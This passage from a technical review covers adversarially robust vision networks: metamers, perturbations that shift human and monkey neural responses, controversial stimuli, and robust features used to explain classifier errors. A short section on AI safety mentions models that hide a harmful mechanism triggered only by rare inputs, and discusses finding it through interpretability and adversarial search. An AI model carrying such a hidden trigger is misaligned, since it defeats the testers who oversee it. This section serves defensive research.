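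Depth matters because each layer receives only what the previous layers pass on. If two images have the same activations in one layer, they have the same activations in every later layer, so the set of possible metamers can grow with depth but never shrink. Early layers discard little, so their metamers look like copies of the photograph. Later layers may discard a lot, and the search doesn't have to remove starting noise that doesn't affect the layer's activations.

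Feather and colleagues kept a metamer only if the activations it produced matched the photograph's far better than chance, judged against a million random pairs of training examples, and the network assigned both images to the same class. So if people fail to recognise a metamer, they differ from the network.

The photographs came from 16 everyday categories, such as bear, chair and truck, with 25 photographs in each. Participants saw an image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a burst of noise, and then clicked one of 16 icons. Guessing would be right about 6% of the time. In an earlier laboratory version, people classified 89% of natural photographs correctly, and the online participants did at least as well. The analysis included 270 people across 12 experiments, and each person saw only one version of any photograph.

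### What people recognise

With ten networks trained in the ordinary way, people's recognition of the metamers fell from layer to layer and was near chance at the last layers. Many metamers from the late layers looked like noise, and people's wrong answers had no detectable pattern. Networks that learn without labels gave similar results.

Adversarial training helped in all five of the vision networks that Feather and colleagues tested. The effect was large in the two architectures they compared in detail, where the type of training accounted for more than 85% of the variation in recognition that other factors in the design left unexplained. Training with random changes of the same size did not bring the same benefit. Similarly, Zhu and colleagues found that weak random noise did little to improve the pictures a classifier could generate.

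Metamers from the late layers of robust networks were still harder to recognise than photographs. The multiple-choice task probably makes this gap look smaller than it is, because people can often pick the right icon out of 16 even when the image is badly distorted.

Two controls tested possible reasons why adversarial training helps. The first added a penalty favouring smooth images to the search for metamers, to test whether smoothness alone explains the benefit. The penalty made a standard network's metamers easier to recognise, but not nearly as easy as those of an adversarially trained network. It smoothed the image without changing the network, so adversarial training could still work by smoothing the network's own responses. In the second control, Feather and colleagues used networks that rely less on texture and more on shape because they were trained on repainted photographs. People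 recognised these networks' metamers no better than those of ordinary networks, so a shift from texture to shape is not enough to explain the benefit of adversarial training.

How robust a network is also explains little about how well people recognise its metamers. Across 26 vision networks, robustness and recognisability had a correlation of 0.73, but most of this came from the difference between adversarially trained networks and the rest. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Feather and colleagues also compared two modified versions of AlexNet, an early image classifier. One blurs its activations before reducing their resolution, and the other begins with fixed filters and noise modelled on the first visual area of the primate brain. The two were equally robust, but people recognised the blurring network's metamers much better,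 mainly those from its middle layers.

Robustness and recognisable metamers are different requirements, so a network can meet one without the other. A robust network gives the same label to images that people cannot tell apart, but it could still treat a photograph and a patch of static as equivalent. A network with recognisable metamers would not, because it treats images as equivalent only if people also put them in the same category.

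Feather and colleagues ran the same kind of test on hearing, with two networks trained to identify the word in the middle of a two-second clip. The 120 listeners chose from 793 words, so guessing would almost never succeed. Metamers from the late layers of the standard networks sounded like noise. Training against small changes to the sound wave made the metamers easier to recognise in four of five cases. Training against changes to the cochleagram, a picture of the sound's frequencies over time that imitates the output of the inner ear, helped more, but many metamers from late layers were still unrecognisable. Adversarial training therefore helps with sound as well as photographs, and how much it helps depends on where in the system the trainer applies the changes.

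Passing the metamer test is weak evidence of human-like vision, as Feather and colleagues acknowledge. A network that merely copied its input from layer to layer would pass perfectly, since its only metamer of a photograph would be the photograph itself. A robust network might do better partly because its late layers preserve more of the image. This cannot be the whole explanation, because people still recognised some late metamers that differed visibly from the original photograph.

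### Invariances peculiar to one network

Feather and colleagues also tested each network's metamers on the other networks. The other networks generally could not recognise metamers from the late layers of a standard ResNet-50, but did much better on those from adversarially trained networks. Across 219 layers of vision networks, the other networks' average accuracy on a layer's metamers closely followed people's accuracy on the same images.

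A two-pixel example shows how people and other networks can fail together. Suppose the first pixel determines the class, and the second is always zero in photographs. Network A uses the sign of $x_1+x_2$ and network B uses the sign of $x_1-x_2$, so both classify every photograph correctly. A person looks only at the first pixel.

To make a metamer of the photograph $(1,0)$ with network A, we start from the noise image $(-1.5,\,0.5)$, for which A's output is −1. Gradient descent raises both pixels by the same amount and stops at $(-0.5,\,1.5)$, where the output is 1, as it is for the photograph. The table compares this metamer with two others made from the same starting noise:

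| Network used in the search | Metamer | Output of A | Output of B | First pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (−0.5, 1.5) | 1 | −2 | −0.5 |
| A robust network that computes $x_1$ | (1, 0.5) | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| A and B together | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Network B and the person both put A's metamer in the wrong class, because only A lets a high second pixel make up for a low first one. Robust training removes A's useless weight on the second pixel, and both B and the person can then recognise the resulting metamer. Feather and colleagues likewise conclude from their results that adversarial training seems to remove invariances peculiar to one network. If it had mainly replaced them with new peculiar ones, other networks would not have recognised the metamers better.

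People might have peculiar invariances of their own, and the failures would then be a general property of recognition systems. Nobody can test this directly, because finding such invariances requires full access to a system's internal responses. Feather and colleagues argue that they are at least avoidable, because changes to models' training and architecture greatly reduced them.

The last row of the table suggests matching several networks at once as another remedy. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, did this by switching networks every ten steps of a 40,000-step search. They used sets of three or four networks and matched layers at 20%, 50% and 80% of each network's depth. Around 25 other networks then classified the results.

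Sets of convolutional networks, which apply small filters across the image, produced metamers that other networks still recognised at the deepest of the three levels. This was true of standard as well as robust networks. Lukas and colleagues report an average accuracy of 41.9% for late metamers, compared with less than 20% in most earlier experiments. Standard convolutional networks therefore seem to keep the information that makes an object recognisable, although each ignores different things. This fits the recognisable pictures that Fort and Lakshminarayanan obtained from standard networks.

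Combining networks did not work as well with vision transformers. Standard transformers produced metamers that were neither natural-looking nor recognisable to other networks, while robust ones produced clear, natural-looking images that other networks often misclassified. The method may need networks that ignore different things, and transformers may share more of their invariances.

The scores in this study come from networks, so the claim that convolutional networks have more human-like metamers depends on the earlier correlation between people and networks. That correlation may not hold for images optimised on several networks together. Adversarial examples made this way transfer better to other networks, even though people cannot see what the examples have in common. Metamers from the robust transformers had the opposite problem, looking natural but scoring poorly. Lukas and colleagues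 acknowledge that small changes can cause the scoring networks to misclassify images that people identify easily.

### Small changes that alter what people report

Metamers test what a network ignores, whereas *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) tested what it is sensitive to. Gaziv and colleagues searched for small changes to photographs that alter a network's answer, then showed the changed photographs to people.

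The study used the nine animal classes of Restricted ImageNet and four versions of ResNet-50, one standard and three adversarially trained with L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. Most of the changes to the images had L2 norms of up to 30. Spread evenly, a change with a norm of 30 alters each pixel value by about 8% of the brightness range. Random noise of that size does not stop people from recognising an object, and two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. The 119 participants, recruited online, saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose one of nine animals.

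In one experiment, the image changes could push the network toward any wrong category. At a budget of 30, when the changes were found with the robust network trained at a budget of 3, about 90% of people's reports no longer named the original category. Changes of the same size found with the standard network had almost no effect on people.

In the other experiment, the search targeted a particular animal. People chose that animal about 60% of the time when the changes came from the networks trained at budgets of 3 and 10; guessing would give about 11%. The standard network's changes again had no such effect. Neither did blending in a real photograph of the target animal up to the same distance, which moves the image only about a quarter of the way towards that photograph.

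The effect did not depend much on the starting image:

| Starting image | People who chose the intended animal |
|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 60% |
| Photographs of the same animals from another source | 51% |
| Arbitrary pictures from the internet | 55% |
| Random noise | 70% |

Gaziv and colleagues also altered images towards two animals at once, and people's answers then tended to divide between the two. The method also worked for new target categories, though less well. For these, the search moved the image towards the average representation of 60 photographs of the new category, so the network needed no output for it.

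Gaziv and colleagues describe the results as "wormholes", short paths from one human category to another. The altered image may simply contain visible parts of the other animal, although the word suggests an illusion. Viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference, so the reports were probably not mistakes caused by a brief glance. The budget is also ten times the one used in training and not far below the budget of 40 at which Santurkar and colleagues produced recognisable pictures. If the parts are visible, the experiment confirms with controlled measurements that people recognise what a robust network's gradients add to an image, and shows how little change is enough for them to do so.

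More robustness did not always help. Changes made with the network trained at a budget of 3 had to be about 9 in size to get people to choose the target 10% of the time, compared with about 11 for the network trained at 10. The network trained at a budget of 1 was much less effective than either. This peak at a moderate budget resembles the rise and fall that Srinivas and colleagues found in their measure of readable gradients.

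The match between people and robust networks was also incomplete. Gaziv and colleagues gave the changed images to a second robust network, trained the same way from a different random start. The changes had to be about twice as large to shift people's answers as often as this network's.

### Predicting and controlling neurons

A network can also serve as a model of the brain. A common test is to fit a weighted combination of a layer's activations to neurons' recorded responses and check its predictions on new images. Feather and colleagues compared these scores with the recognisability of metamers across 26 vision networks and found no correlation that remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Networks can therefore predict the brain's responses to photographs about equally well but differ greatly in which changes to an image leave their activations unaffected. Using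 a model to change neurons' responses is a harder test, because it takes the model beyond the images used to fit it.

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, carried out adversarial attacks on the inferior temporal (IT) cortex of a macaque monkey. IT is the last stage of the brain's main pathway for recognising objects, and its neurons respond to complex things such as faces and hands. The electrodes recorded from 21 sites, each of which may pick up several neurons. For site $i$ with response $r_i$, the measure of sensitivity was

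$$\tilde s_i(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{\sigma_i}\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\varepsilon}\big|r_i(x)-r_i(x+\delta)\big|\Big]$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the site's response across ordinary photographs. If a site's response varies by 20 spikes per second between photographs and an attack typically changes it by 30, the sensitivity is 1.5. Dividing by $\sigma_i$ makes it possible to compare neurons with the units of an artificial network.

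Nobody can compute the gradient of a monkey's neuron, so Guo and colleagues attacked a model of it. After comparing many candidates, they chose an adversarially trained ResNet-50 as the best starting point and added an output for each recording site. They attacked this model, showed the monkey the original and altered photographs, and trained the model further on the recorded responses, repeating the cycle over six days. Between the second and sixth days, the effect of the smallest attacks on the real neurons grew by a factor of 2.7.

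The IT sites were about ten times less sensitive than the units in the last layer before the output of a standard ResNet-50. They were slightly more sensitive than the corresponding units in two robust networks trained at an L2 budget of 3. The neurons' true sensitivity may be higher, since the attacks on them relied on an imperfect model, while the attacks on the networks used exact gradients. Even changes with an L2 norm of 1, which is smaller than turning a single pixel from black to white, affected the neurons.

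This seems to conflict with the finding that people are only about half as sensitive as a robust network. One possible explanation is that a decision depends on many neurons together, and a change designed for one site may not affect the others in a way that alters the decision. The attacks on people were also less well adapted, because they came from a network not fitted to human responses, while Guo and colleagues refitted theirs to the monkey every day.

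With a budget of 10, Guo and colleagues altered photographs from a category to which a site responded weakly, such as dogs, and raised its response to 310 spikes per second on average. The same sites averaged 216 spikes per second for their preferred categories, but the altered photographs usually did not look like members of those categories. A neuron that seems to prefer one kind of object can respond even more strongly to a slightly altered picture of something else, so what it shares with a robust model's unit may not be a semantic feature.

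Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) tried to control several IT sites at once (*Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*). They recorded three macaques' responses to photographs on one day, fitted a model overnight, typically to ten sites, and tested altered photographs the next day. The simplest goal was to raise one site's activity and leave the others unchanged. In one example, a site that gave between 54 and 294 spikes per second for the original photographs averaged 514 for the altered ones. The other sites mostly changed little.

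They also targeted chosen combinations of sites. On average, the activity moved in the intended direction by 2.7 times its normal variation, about two and a half times as far as in unintended directions. The model correctly predicted which combinations would be easier to produce but overestimated the size of the effects. In a test that imitated natural eye movements across a scene, they used eleven such combinations to write the letters "MIT" recognisably in the recorded activity.

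The altered photographs in these experiments looked almost the same as the originals, so a change can strongly and predictably affect high-level visual neurons without being readable to a person. Agreement between a model and the brain therefore does not by itself explain why robust gradients look meaningful.

The experiment also relied on a single leading model, so its success does not show that adversarial training made the control possible. Reznik and colleagues place the experiment among the studies that used adversarially trained networks. They also cite Prince, Wang and colleagues (2026) for a direct comparison in which such networks gave stronger control of neurons than non-robust ones. That comparison and Guo and colleagues' choice of a robust network as the best starting model suggest that the advantage of robust networks in experiments on people extends to neurons.

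### Shared sensitivities and category boundaries

Reznik and colleagues point out that images can transfer from a model to a person when the two correspond only in part, so transfer cannot establish that they draw the boundaries between categories in the same places. A linear example shows how large the remaining difference can be. Suppose a model decides between two classes by the sign of $m\cdot x$ and a person by the sign of $h\cdot x$, where $m$ and $h$ are vectors of length one. The most effective change for the model is $\delta=\varepsilon m$, which changes the person's evidence by

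$$h\cdot\delta=\varepsilon\,(h\cdot m)$$

If the angle between the vectors is 60 degrees, $h\cdot m$ is 0.5. A change designed on the model then needs twice the budget to work on the person as on the model, which is the ratio Gaziv and colleagues found between people and a second robust network. But the two boundaries also meet at 60 degrees, so if the inputs were spread evenly in all directions, the model and the person would disagree on a third of them.

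The same ratio would appear if the two boundaries coincided and the person needed twice as much evidence before changing an answer. The perturbation experiments cannot distinguish these cases, because they only test changes chosen for their effect on the model. They do show that robust networks share more of people's sensitivities than standard networks do, since changes chosen for a standard network have almost no effect on people. To find out where the boundaries differ, researchers need controversial stimuli, which are images optimised so that two models confidently classify them differently.

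## Searching for images on which robust models and people disagree

Searching for disagreement is a harder test than a transfer experiment, because a person who must choose between two models' conflicting answers can agree with at most one.

In the linear example, suppose two models' vectors each lie 60 degrees from the person's, on opposite sides. Both models pass the transfer test, and each agrees with the person on two thirds of evenly spread inputs. But where the models disagree with each other, the person agrees with each only half the time. If one model's vector matched the person's exactly, the person would agree with that model whenever the two models disagreed.

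### Controversial stimuli on small images

Ordinary photographs rarely reveal how accurate models differ, because the models mostly give the same answers on them. In *Controversial stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) imagine a network that tells pets from wild animals by the traces a camera leaves in the image. Owners photograph pets with phones, while professionals photograph wild animals with better equipment. This network could be more accurate than one that relies on the animals' appearance, yet less like a person. Brain recordings have a similar limitation. *Universally Controversial Stimuli Reveal Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that standard and robust audio networks predict the brain's responses to natural sounds almost equally well.

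To make a controversial stimulus for models A and B, Golan and colleagues chose a target class for each, such as 7 for A and 3 for B. They started from noise and followed the gradient of the score

$$\min\{\,p_A(7),\;\;1-p_A(3),\;\;p_B(3),\;\;1-p_B(7)\,\}$$

The score is high only if A detects a 7 and no 3 while B detects a 3 and no 7. If A gives the 7 a probability of 0.9 and the 3 a probability of 0.1, while B gives the 3 a probability of 0.8 and the 7 a probability of 0.05, the score is 0.8. The models rated each class separately, so they could detect several digits in an image or none.

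In the experiment on handwritten digits, 30 people rated how likely each digit was to be present in 100 ordinary images and 720 controversial ones, which were made using every pair of nine models. When both models were ordinary classifiers, people usually saw no digit, even if one of the models had been trained on many images without digits. Images made with a network adversarially trained under an L2 budget contained traces of digits, and people tended to agree with that network's answers.

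Across all the images, the best predictor of people's ratings was a model that learns what images of each digit look like and picks the digit that best explains the image. The L2-trained network came fourth, and a network trained under an L-infinity budget did significantly worse. In a second experiment, with 60 people and seven CIFAR-10 models, the best predictor was JEM, the classifier that Grathwohl and colleagues trained to model the density of images. The two adversarially trained networks came next, ahead of the ordinary classifiers. JEM's lead came from the ordinary photographs, but on the controversial images alone it did not differ significantly from the robust networks.

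These results favour robust networks over standard ones, but no model in either experiment predicted a participant's ratings as well as the other participants' average ratings did.

### Images that change for people but not for the model

People and models can also disagree when a change to an image leads people to label it differently but leaves the model's answer the same. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, call the result an *invariance-based adversarial example*. In an ordinary adversarial example, the change alters the model's answer but not the label people would give.

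Jacobsen and colleagues built an ImageNet classifier that can run backwards. Its last layer contains as many numbers as the image. Only 1,000 of these, the logits, determine the classification. The researchers combined the logits of one photograph with the remaining numbers of another and ran the network backwards. The resulting picture looked like the second photograph, but the classifier gave it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 classes as it gave the first photograph. A gradient search produced similar pictures for an ordinary ResNet-152.

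Adversarial training may worsen this problem. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, reports that robust classifiers are more vulnerable than undefended ones to invariance-based examples within the perturbation budget. Engstrom and colleagues' work might suggest that adversarial training is a cure, because when they matched a target's representation in a robust network, the picture came to look like the target.

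Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, explain why. Suppose people see a handwritten 3 as a 5 once it has changed by 0.3 in a certain direction. A model that gives the same answer for every change up to 0.4 must still classify the image as a 3 between 0.3 and 0.4, where people see a 5. Requiring the same answer only for smaller changes avoids this error, but the model may then misclassify images with larger changes that don't alter the digit.

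Choosing a better measure of distance does not easily solve this problem. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance that always puts images of the same class closer together than images of different classes is as hard as the classification task itself. With such a distance, one could classify any image by copying the label of its nearest labelled neighbour.

To test the argument, they took handwritten digits and found the nearest training image of a different class, allowing small shifts and rotations. They then moved each digit towards that image as far as an L-infinity budget allowed, and asked 40 people to label the results. At a budget of 0.3, this changed the label people gave to 21 of 100 digits, and at 0.4 it changed 37. The table gives the share of these changed digits on which each model agreed with people's new label:

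| Model | Budget 0.3 | Budget 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarially trained, L2 budget 2 | 5% | 19% |
| Adversarially trained, L-infinity budget 0.3 | 0% | 16% |

Tramèr and colleagues used small numbers of images, but among the networks they trained, agreement with people fell as the training budget rose. Even networks trained at budgets below 0.1 agreed with people less than the undefended network did.

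They also tested a published model with a mathematical guarantee of at least 87% accuracy on the test set for any change up to 0.4. On 50 digits that one of the researchers had altered by hand within this limit, the model agreed with people only 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it assumes that no change within the limit alters the right label.

Tramèr and colleagues trace the problem to *overly robust features*, which predict the label in the dataset even after large changes to the image but do not define the class. In MNIST, for instance, the number of bright pixels helps identify an 8, even after changes of up to 0.4. Moayeri and colleagues found that backgrounds in photographs can play a similar role.

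The budgets in this experiment are much larger than those for photographs. An L-infinity budget of 0.4 is about 25 times the usual 4/255 for ImageNet. Tramèr and colleagues turned a goldfinch into a pineapple with a change of 19 in L2 norm, far above the common training budget of 3. The forced errors they describe are therefore unlikely to explain most disagreements between people and current ImageNet models.

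### Robust ImageNet classifiers against one another

Golan and colleagues generated images on which two robust networks disagreed, but people often could not recognise anything in them. Reznik and colleagues consider such images a less direct test of the boundaries between categories, because classifiers learn to distinguish objects from one another, not from meaningless patterns. They therefore searched only among pictures that the image generator BigGAN could produce.

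BigGAN makes a picture from 128 random numbers and a description of the class. The search varied these numbers and the proportions of a mixture of two classes, such as lion and golden retriever. For classifiers $f$ and $g$ with target classes A and B, it minimised

$$-\log f(A\mid x)-\log g(B\mid x)$$

If both classifiers give their target a probability of 0.99, this sum is 0.02. If one of them gives only 0.01, the sum rises to 4.6, so it is low only when both probabilities are high. Reznik and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm, which generates 22 pictures at a time and shifts its search towards the better ones. It doesn't use gradients, so gradient masking cannot affect it.

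The four classifiers were two convolutional networks, ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L, and two transformers, ViT-B and Swin-L. All had undergone adversarial training with an L-infinity budget of 4/255. The search covered all six pairs of classifiers and all ordered pairs of eight classes, including birds, frogs, ships, trucks, lions and retrievers. Reznik and colleagues kept the three most controversial pictures for each combination, 1,008 in all.

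The analysis covers the judgments of 60 participants, after four others were excluded for careless answers. Each participant saw 168 pictures, and ten people judged each picture. Participants had unlimited time to choose between the two target classes and marked each answer as certain, hesitating or a guess.

| Pictures | Source of the prediction | Agreement with a participant's answer |
|---|---|---|
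| Made to target the classifier | Each of the four classifiers | 48.6–51.3% |
| The same | Majority of the other nine participants | 85.0–86.8% |
| Made with two other classifiers | Each of the four classifiers | 64.6–72.0% |
| All 1,008 | Each of 17 further robust classifiers | 60.7–73.2%, average 67.3% |
| All 1,008 | One other participant | 81.3% on average |

Unclear pictures do not explain the low agreement in the first row. Even when all ten people gave the same answer, the targeted classifiers agreed with them only 45.3% to 54.5% of the time. When participants said they were certain, the classifiers matched their answers 48.0% to 52.6% of the time, while the majority answer of the other participants matched about 93% of the time. Accounting for the strength of each prediction and each person's confidence revealed a weak match for the two convolutional networks and no significant match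 for the transformers.

### What chance agreement shows

Part of the result follows from the experiment's design. The two targeted classifiers always give opposite answers, and participants can choose only between those answers, so every response agrees with exactly one of the two. Average agreement across the four classifiers therefore has to be about 50%, however closely the classifiers resemble people.

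A single classifier could still have done much better than the others. Reznik and colleagues showed this in a simulation that generated artificial human answers from one classifier's predictions, with about as much inconsistency as in real people's answers. That classifier agreed with the artificial answers 85.5% to 87.9% of the time on the pictures made to target it. In the real experiment, none of the four classifiers agreed with people noticeably more than the others did.

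Chance agreement also doesn't show how common the disagreements are. If the two models in the linear example were one degree from the person instead of 60, each would disagree with the person on fewer than 1% of evenly spread inputs. If we searched for inputs on which the models disagreed with each other, the person would still agree with each model on 50% of them. However, Reznik and colleagues found 991 of the 1,008 pictures they wanted with eight searches per combination, so the disagreements cannot be extremely rare among the pictures BigGAN can make.

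The 17 other classifiers give better evidence of a general difference between models and people, because the researchers did not use them to make or select the pictures. They agreed with a participant 14 percentage points less often than another participant did. This comparison is also fairer, since nobody can search for pictures that target one particular person.

Pairs of these 17 classifiers agreed with each other 67.2% of the time, about as often as they agreed with people. They evidently don't share a single non-human way of drawing the boundaries. They may share some errors, since a rough calculation suggests that models with these scores and independent errors would agree only about 60% of the time.

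Among the 17 classifiers, agreement with people did not correlate significantly with robust accuracy, clean accuracy or size. Feather and colleagues similarly found no significant link, among adversarially trained networks, between how robust a network was and how recognisable its metamers were. But all 17 classifiers are highly robust, with accuracies of 42% to 64% under a strong PGD attack, so comparing them cannot show how they differ from a standard network.

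Reznik and colleagues tested no standard classifier, so their results show that adversarial training does not make a model categorise as people do, but not whether it brings the model closer to doing so than standard training does. They acknowledge that they studied only one type of attack, one attack budget and one trained copy of each network. The networks also differed in their training data and methods, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of architecture.

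### Measuring the region that a network assigns to a class

A controversial picture reveals one point where a model and people differ. Salvatore and colleagues tried to measure the whole set of images that a network confidently assigns to a class $c$, which they call its *perceptual manifold*:

$$\{\,x\in[0,1]^D:\;p(c\mid x)>0.9\,\}$$

For CIFAR-10, $D$ is 3,072. To sample this set, they began with an image whose pixel values were uniform random noise, then followed the gradient that raises the probability of the class. They stopped as soon as the probability passed 90%. With up to a million such samples, they calculated the *participation ratio*

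$$d=\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the samples along the $j$-th principal direction. If the samples vary equally in three directions, $d$ is 3. If the variances are 8, 1 and 1, $d$ is about 1.5, because most of the variation lies in one direction.

The participation ratio was about 3,060 dimensions for a standard network, about 250 for the most robust networks and about 10 for real photographs. A second method, based on the distances between neighbouring samples, gave the same order, with 500 or more dimensions for the standard network, around 150 for the most robust ones and about 20 for photographs. On ImageNet, the participation ratio of a standard ResNet-50 exceeded 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions, compared with about 20 for photographs.

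Salvatore and colleagues argue that adversarial examples arise because the region a network assigns to each class has high dimension. A random point in the $D$-dimensional cube of possible images has an expected squared distance of about $(D-d)/6$ from a flat, unbounded $d$-dimensional set through another random point. For $d=10$, this is about 510, nearly as far as another random image. For $d=3{,}060$, it is only 2. If the "cat" region extends in almost every dimension, a picture of a truck will lie close to it. As they predicted, the search had to move noise images further before networks with lower participation ratios assigned them to a class. These networks tend to be more robust.

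### How the starting noise affects the measured dimension

Uniform noise would give almost the same participation ratio as the standard network's samples. The noise varies equally in all 3,072 directions, so its ratio would be about 3,063 with a million samples. A small change to a noise image is enough for a standard network to assign it to a class, so the samples remain almost as varied as the noise. Their flat spatial frequency spectrum, like that of white noise, confirms this.

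Starting the search from photographs would probably give a very different figure, even though the network's "cat" region would be the same. A standard network will call a photograph of a truck a cat after a tiny change, so samples made this way would vary along about as few dimensions as photographs do. Salvatore and colleagues repeated the search from photographs, but only to compare the distances it travelled.

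Mathematically, the region has all 3,072 dimensions for both robust and standard networks, because a network's output changes continuously. If an image has a class probability of 95%, every image close enough to it has a probability above 90%. The participation ratio measures how varied the samples are, and that variety depends on where the search starts and when it stops.

This also weakens the evidence that dimension causes vulnerability. A short search leaves most of the noise intact, which gives a high ratio, while a long search can replace the noise with patterns typical of the class. Robust networks generally need longer searches because small changes affect their outputs less. So we would expect the ratio to fall with robustness and distance even if the shape of the class region had no separate effect.

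Whatever the region's dimension, the standard network's result still shows a serious mismatch with people, because almost any noise image is close to another that the network confidently calls a cat. The lower ratios of robust networks are also informative. For the lowest ratios, the search moved the images a squared distance of about 600, more than the average of 512 between two random noise images, so the starting noise probably explains much less of the result. The search evidently turns many different noise images into similar patterns.

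The 90% threshold makes networks harder to compare. Standard networks often classify test photographs with at least 95% confidence, while robust networks are typically only 60% to 70% confident when they are correct. The threshold therefore includes most photographs for a standard network but excludes many ordinary, correctly classified ones for a robust network. For a robust network, the search must produce an image that the network classifies more confidently than it typically classifies a real photograph. A lower threshold would add lower-confidence images to the region and stop the search earlier, which would probably raise the robust networks' ratios.

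A network's confidence can also change without changing its decisions. With two classes, tripling both logits raises a probability of 70% to 93%, but the predicted class for every image stays the same, and so does robust accuracy. The region of images above a fixed confidence threshold would still grow. A fairer comparison would set each network's threshold at its usual confidence on photographs of the class, and repeat the search from several kinds of starting image.

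In the most robust of four networks that Salvatore and colleagues compared in detail, which had 71% robust accuracy, people could recognise horses, dogs and deer in some samples, from classes with participation ratios of 80 to 140. In a network with 60% robust accuracy, dogs and horses were recognisable at ratios of about 300. A network with 43% robust accuracy had ratios between about 1,400 and 3,000, and its samples looked like noise, as did those of the standard network.

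The starting image probably matters here as well. Santurkar and colleagues obtained recognisable pictures of many classes from a robust network, but they began with blurry images that already had the typical colours and layout of the class. Even the most robust networks produced recognisable samples for only a few classes when started from uniform noise. This limits what we can learn from readable gradients, because a gradient that adds clear features to a photograph may add much less recognisable ones to an image unlike any photograph.

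### Why successful transfer and disagreement can coexist

Adversarial training directly constrains a network only near the training images. On ImageNet, an L-infinity budget of 4/255 allows a change of at most about 6 in L2 norm, while two photographs are typically about 130 apart. Reznik and colleagues point out that their pictures could lie well outside the small regions around the training images, where the training objective does not directly constrain the boundaries between classes.

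A line of images could run from a photograph of a dog to one of a cat at an L2 distance of 130. Training with an L2 budget of 3 fixes the correct answer only within 3 units of either photograph, so the boundary can fall anywhere in between. One robust network might change its answer from "dog" to "cat" at 40 units and another at 90, while a person changes at 65. Moving towards the cat makes "cat" more likely for all three, so a large enough change designed on either network will also affect the person. But the networks disagree on every image between 40 and 90, and the person agrees with each of them on half of that stretch.

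Reznik and colleagues suggest that training classifiers to model what images of each class look like might help, because this could also guide the network on images unlike the training photographs. Golan and colleagues' results on small images support this idea, but Reznik and colleagues say it still needs testing on ImageNet.

Differences between the networks may explain some of the apparent conflict. Gaziv and colleagues changed people's answers using networks trained under L2 budgets to recognise nine broad animal classes. Reznik and colleagues used networks trained under an L-infinity budget on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. In Golan and colleagues' digit experiment, the L2-trained network predicted people's ratings better than the L-infinity one, so the type of budget may matter for photographs too.

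## Using readable features to find out what a model has learned

A robust network can help an investigator even if its boundaries between classes differ from those people would draw. Its readable features may suggest that a classifier relies on something irrelevant, such as the background, which the investigator can then test. But the classifier in use is often a standard network, because standard networks tend to be more accurate, and the robust network's features are then only indirect evidence about that classifier.

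### Robustness and interpretability in AI safety

Some AI safety researchers argue that making networks robust and making them understandable are closely related problems. They worry about a model that behaves well in ordinary tests but contains a mechanism for harmful behaviour that only rare inputs activate. Testers are unlikely to find those inputs by chance, but they could examine the model's internal features for signs of the mechanism or run an adversarial search for inputs that activate it. If the features are readable, people can also understand what the search has added to an input.

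Experiments support the link between robustness and readable features in both directions. Engstrom and colleagues obtained more readable features through adversarial training, and Ganz and colleagues obtained some robustness by training for readable gradients. Those who make the argument also conclude from Ilyas and colleagues' mislabelled training sets that people may never understand standard networks intuitively by inspecting them, if those networks rely on useful patterns that people cannot recognise. In that case, it would be better to train networks that are easier to understand from the start.

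One reply is that robustness and readability may both result from regularisation, meaning any constraint in training that keeps a network's function simple. If so, making a network more readable need not make it more robust. If standard networks mostly contain recognisable features that interfere with one another, as the superposition hypothesis suggests, a tool that separates those features could make the networks understandable without retraining.

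Shortcut cues in image classifiers are a much simpler problem than hidden harmful behaviour, but they make a good first test because people can agree on which cues are not part of the object, such as the water around a duck.

### Explaining a standard network's errors

*Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) describes Barlow, a method that looks for patterns in a classifier's mistakes. Barlow passes each image through a separate ResNet-50, adversarially trained with an L2 budget of 3, and records the features in the second-to-last layer. For each class, it selects the 20 features that are most informative about whether the classifier being inspected is wrong. It then fits a small decision tree, which predicts the errors using a series of yes-or-no questions about feature values.

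To show what a feature represents, Singla and colleagues displayed the photographs that activate it most, with heatmaps of the regions responsible. They also altered the photographs to strengthen the feature, as Engstrom and colleagues had done. They allowed changes of up to 500 in L2 distance, which was effectively no limit, since an all-black image and an all-white one are only about 388 apart on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

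On a crowdsourcing site, 312 workers gave 5,971 assessments of 1,200 such displays. For more than 800 features, the workers' average ratings for ease of understanding and confidence were both above 3 out of 5. They found the heatmaps more useful than the altered photographs.

Singla and colleagues used Barlow to examine a standard ResNet-50. The error rates in the last column below follow from their published figures:

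| Images | Feature | Overall error rate | Error rate when the feature is weak | Error rate when it is strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled "purse" | Buckle | 30.9% | 41.8% | 21.0% |
| Classified as "Rhodesian ridgeback" | Dog collar | 20.9% | 31.8% | 16.3% |

The standard network fails to recognise a purse about twice as often when the buckle feature is weak. But a purse that is half hidden or photographed from behind may lack a visible buckle and also be hard to recognise for other reasons. In that case, adding a buckle to the picture might not help the network recognise the purse. Singla and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is correlational and list causal tests as future work.

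They also studied 14 machine learning practitioners at Microsoft. Each examined the errors in two groups of images, and ten could describe the features in both groups. One participant noticed that a feature for "seat belt" looked like a hair detector. But the classifier in this study was the robust ResNet-50 itself, so the results do not show whether a robust network's features help people debug a standard one.

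### The proxy problem

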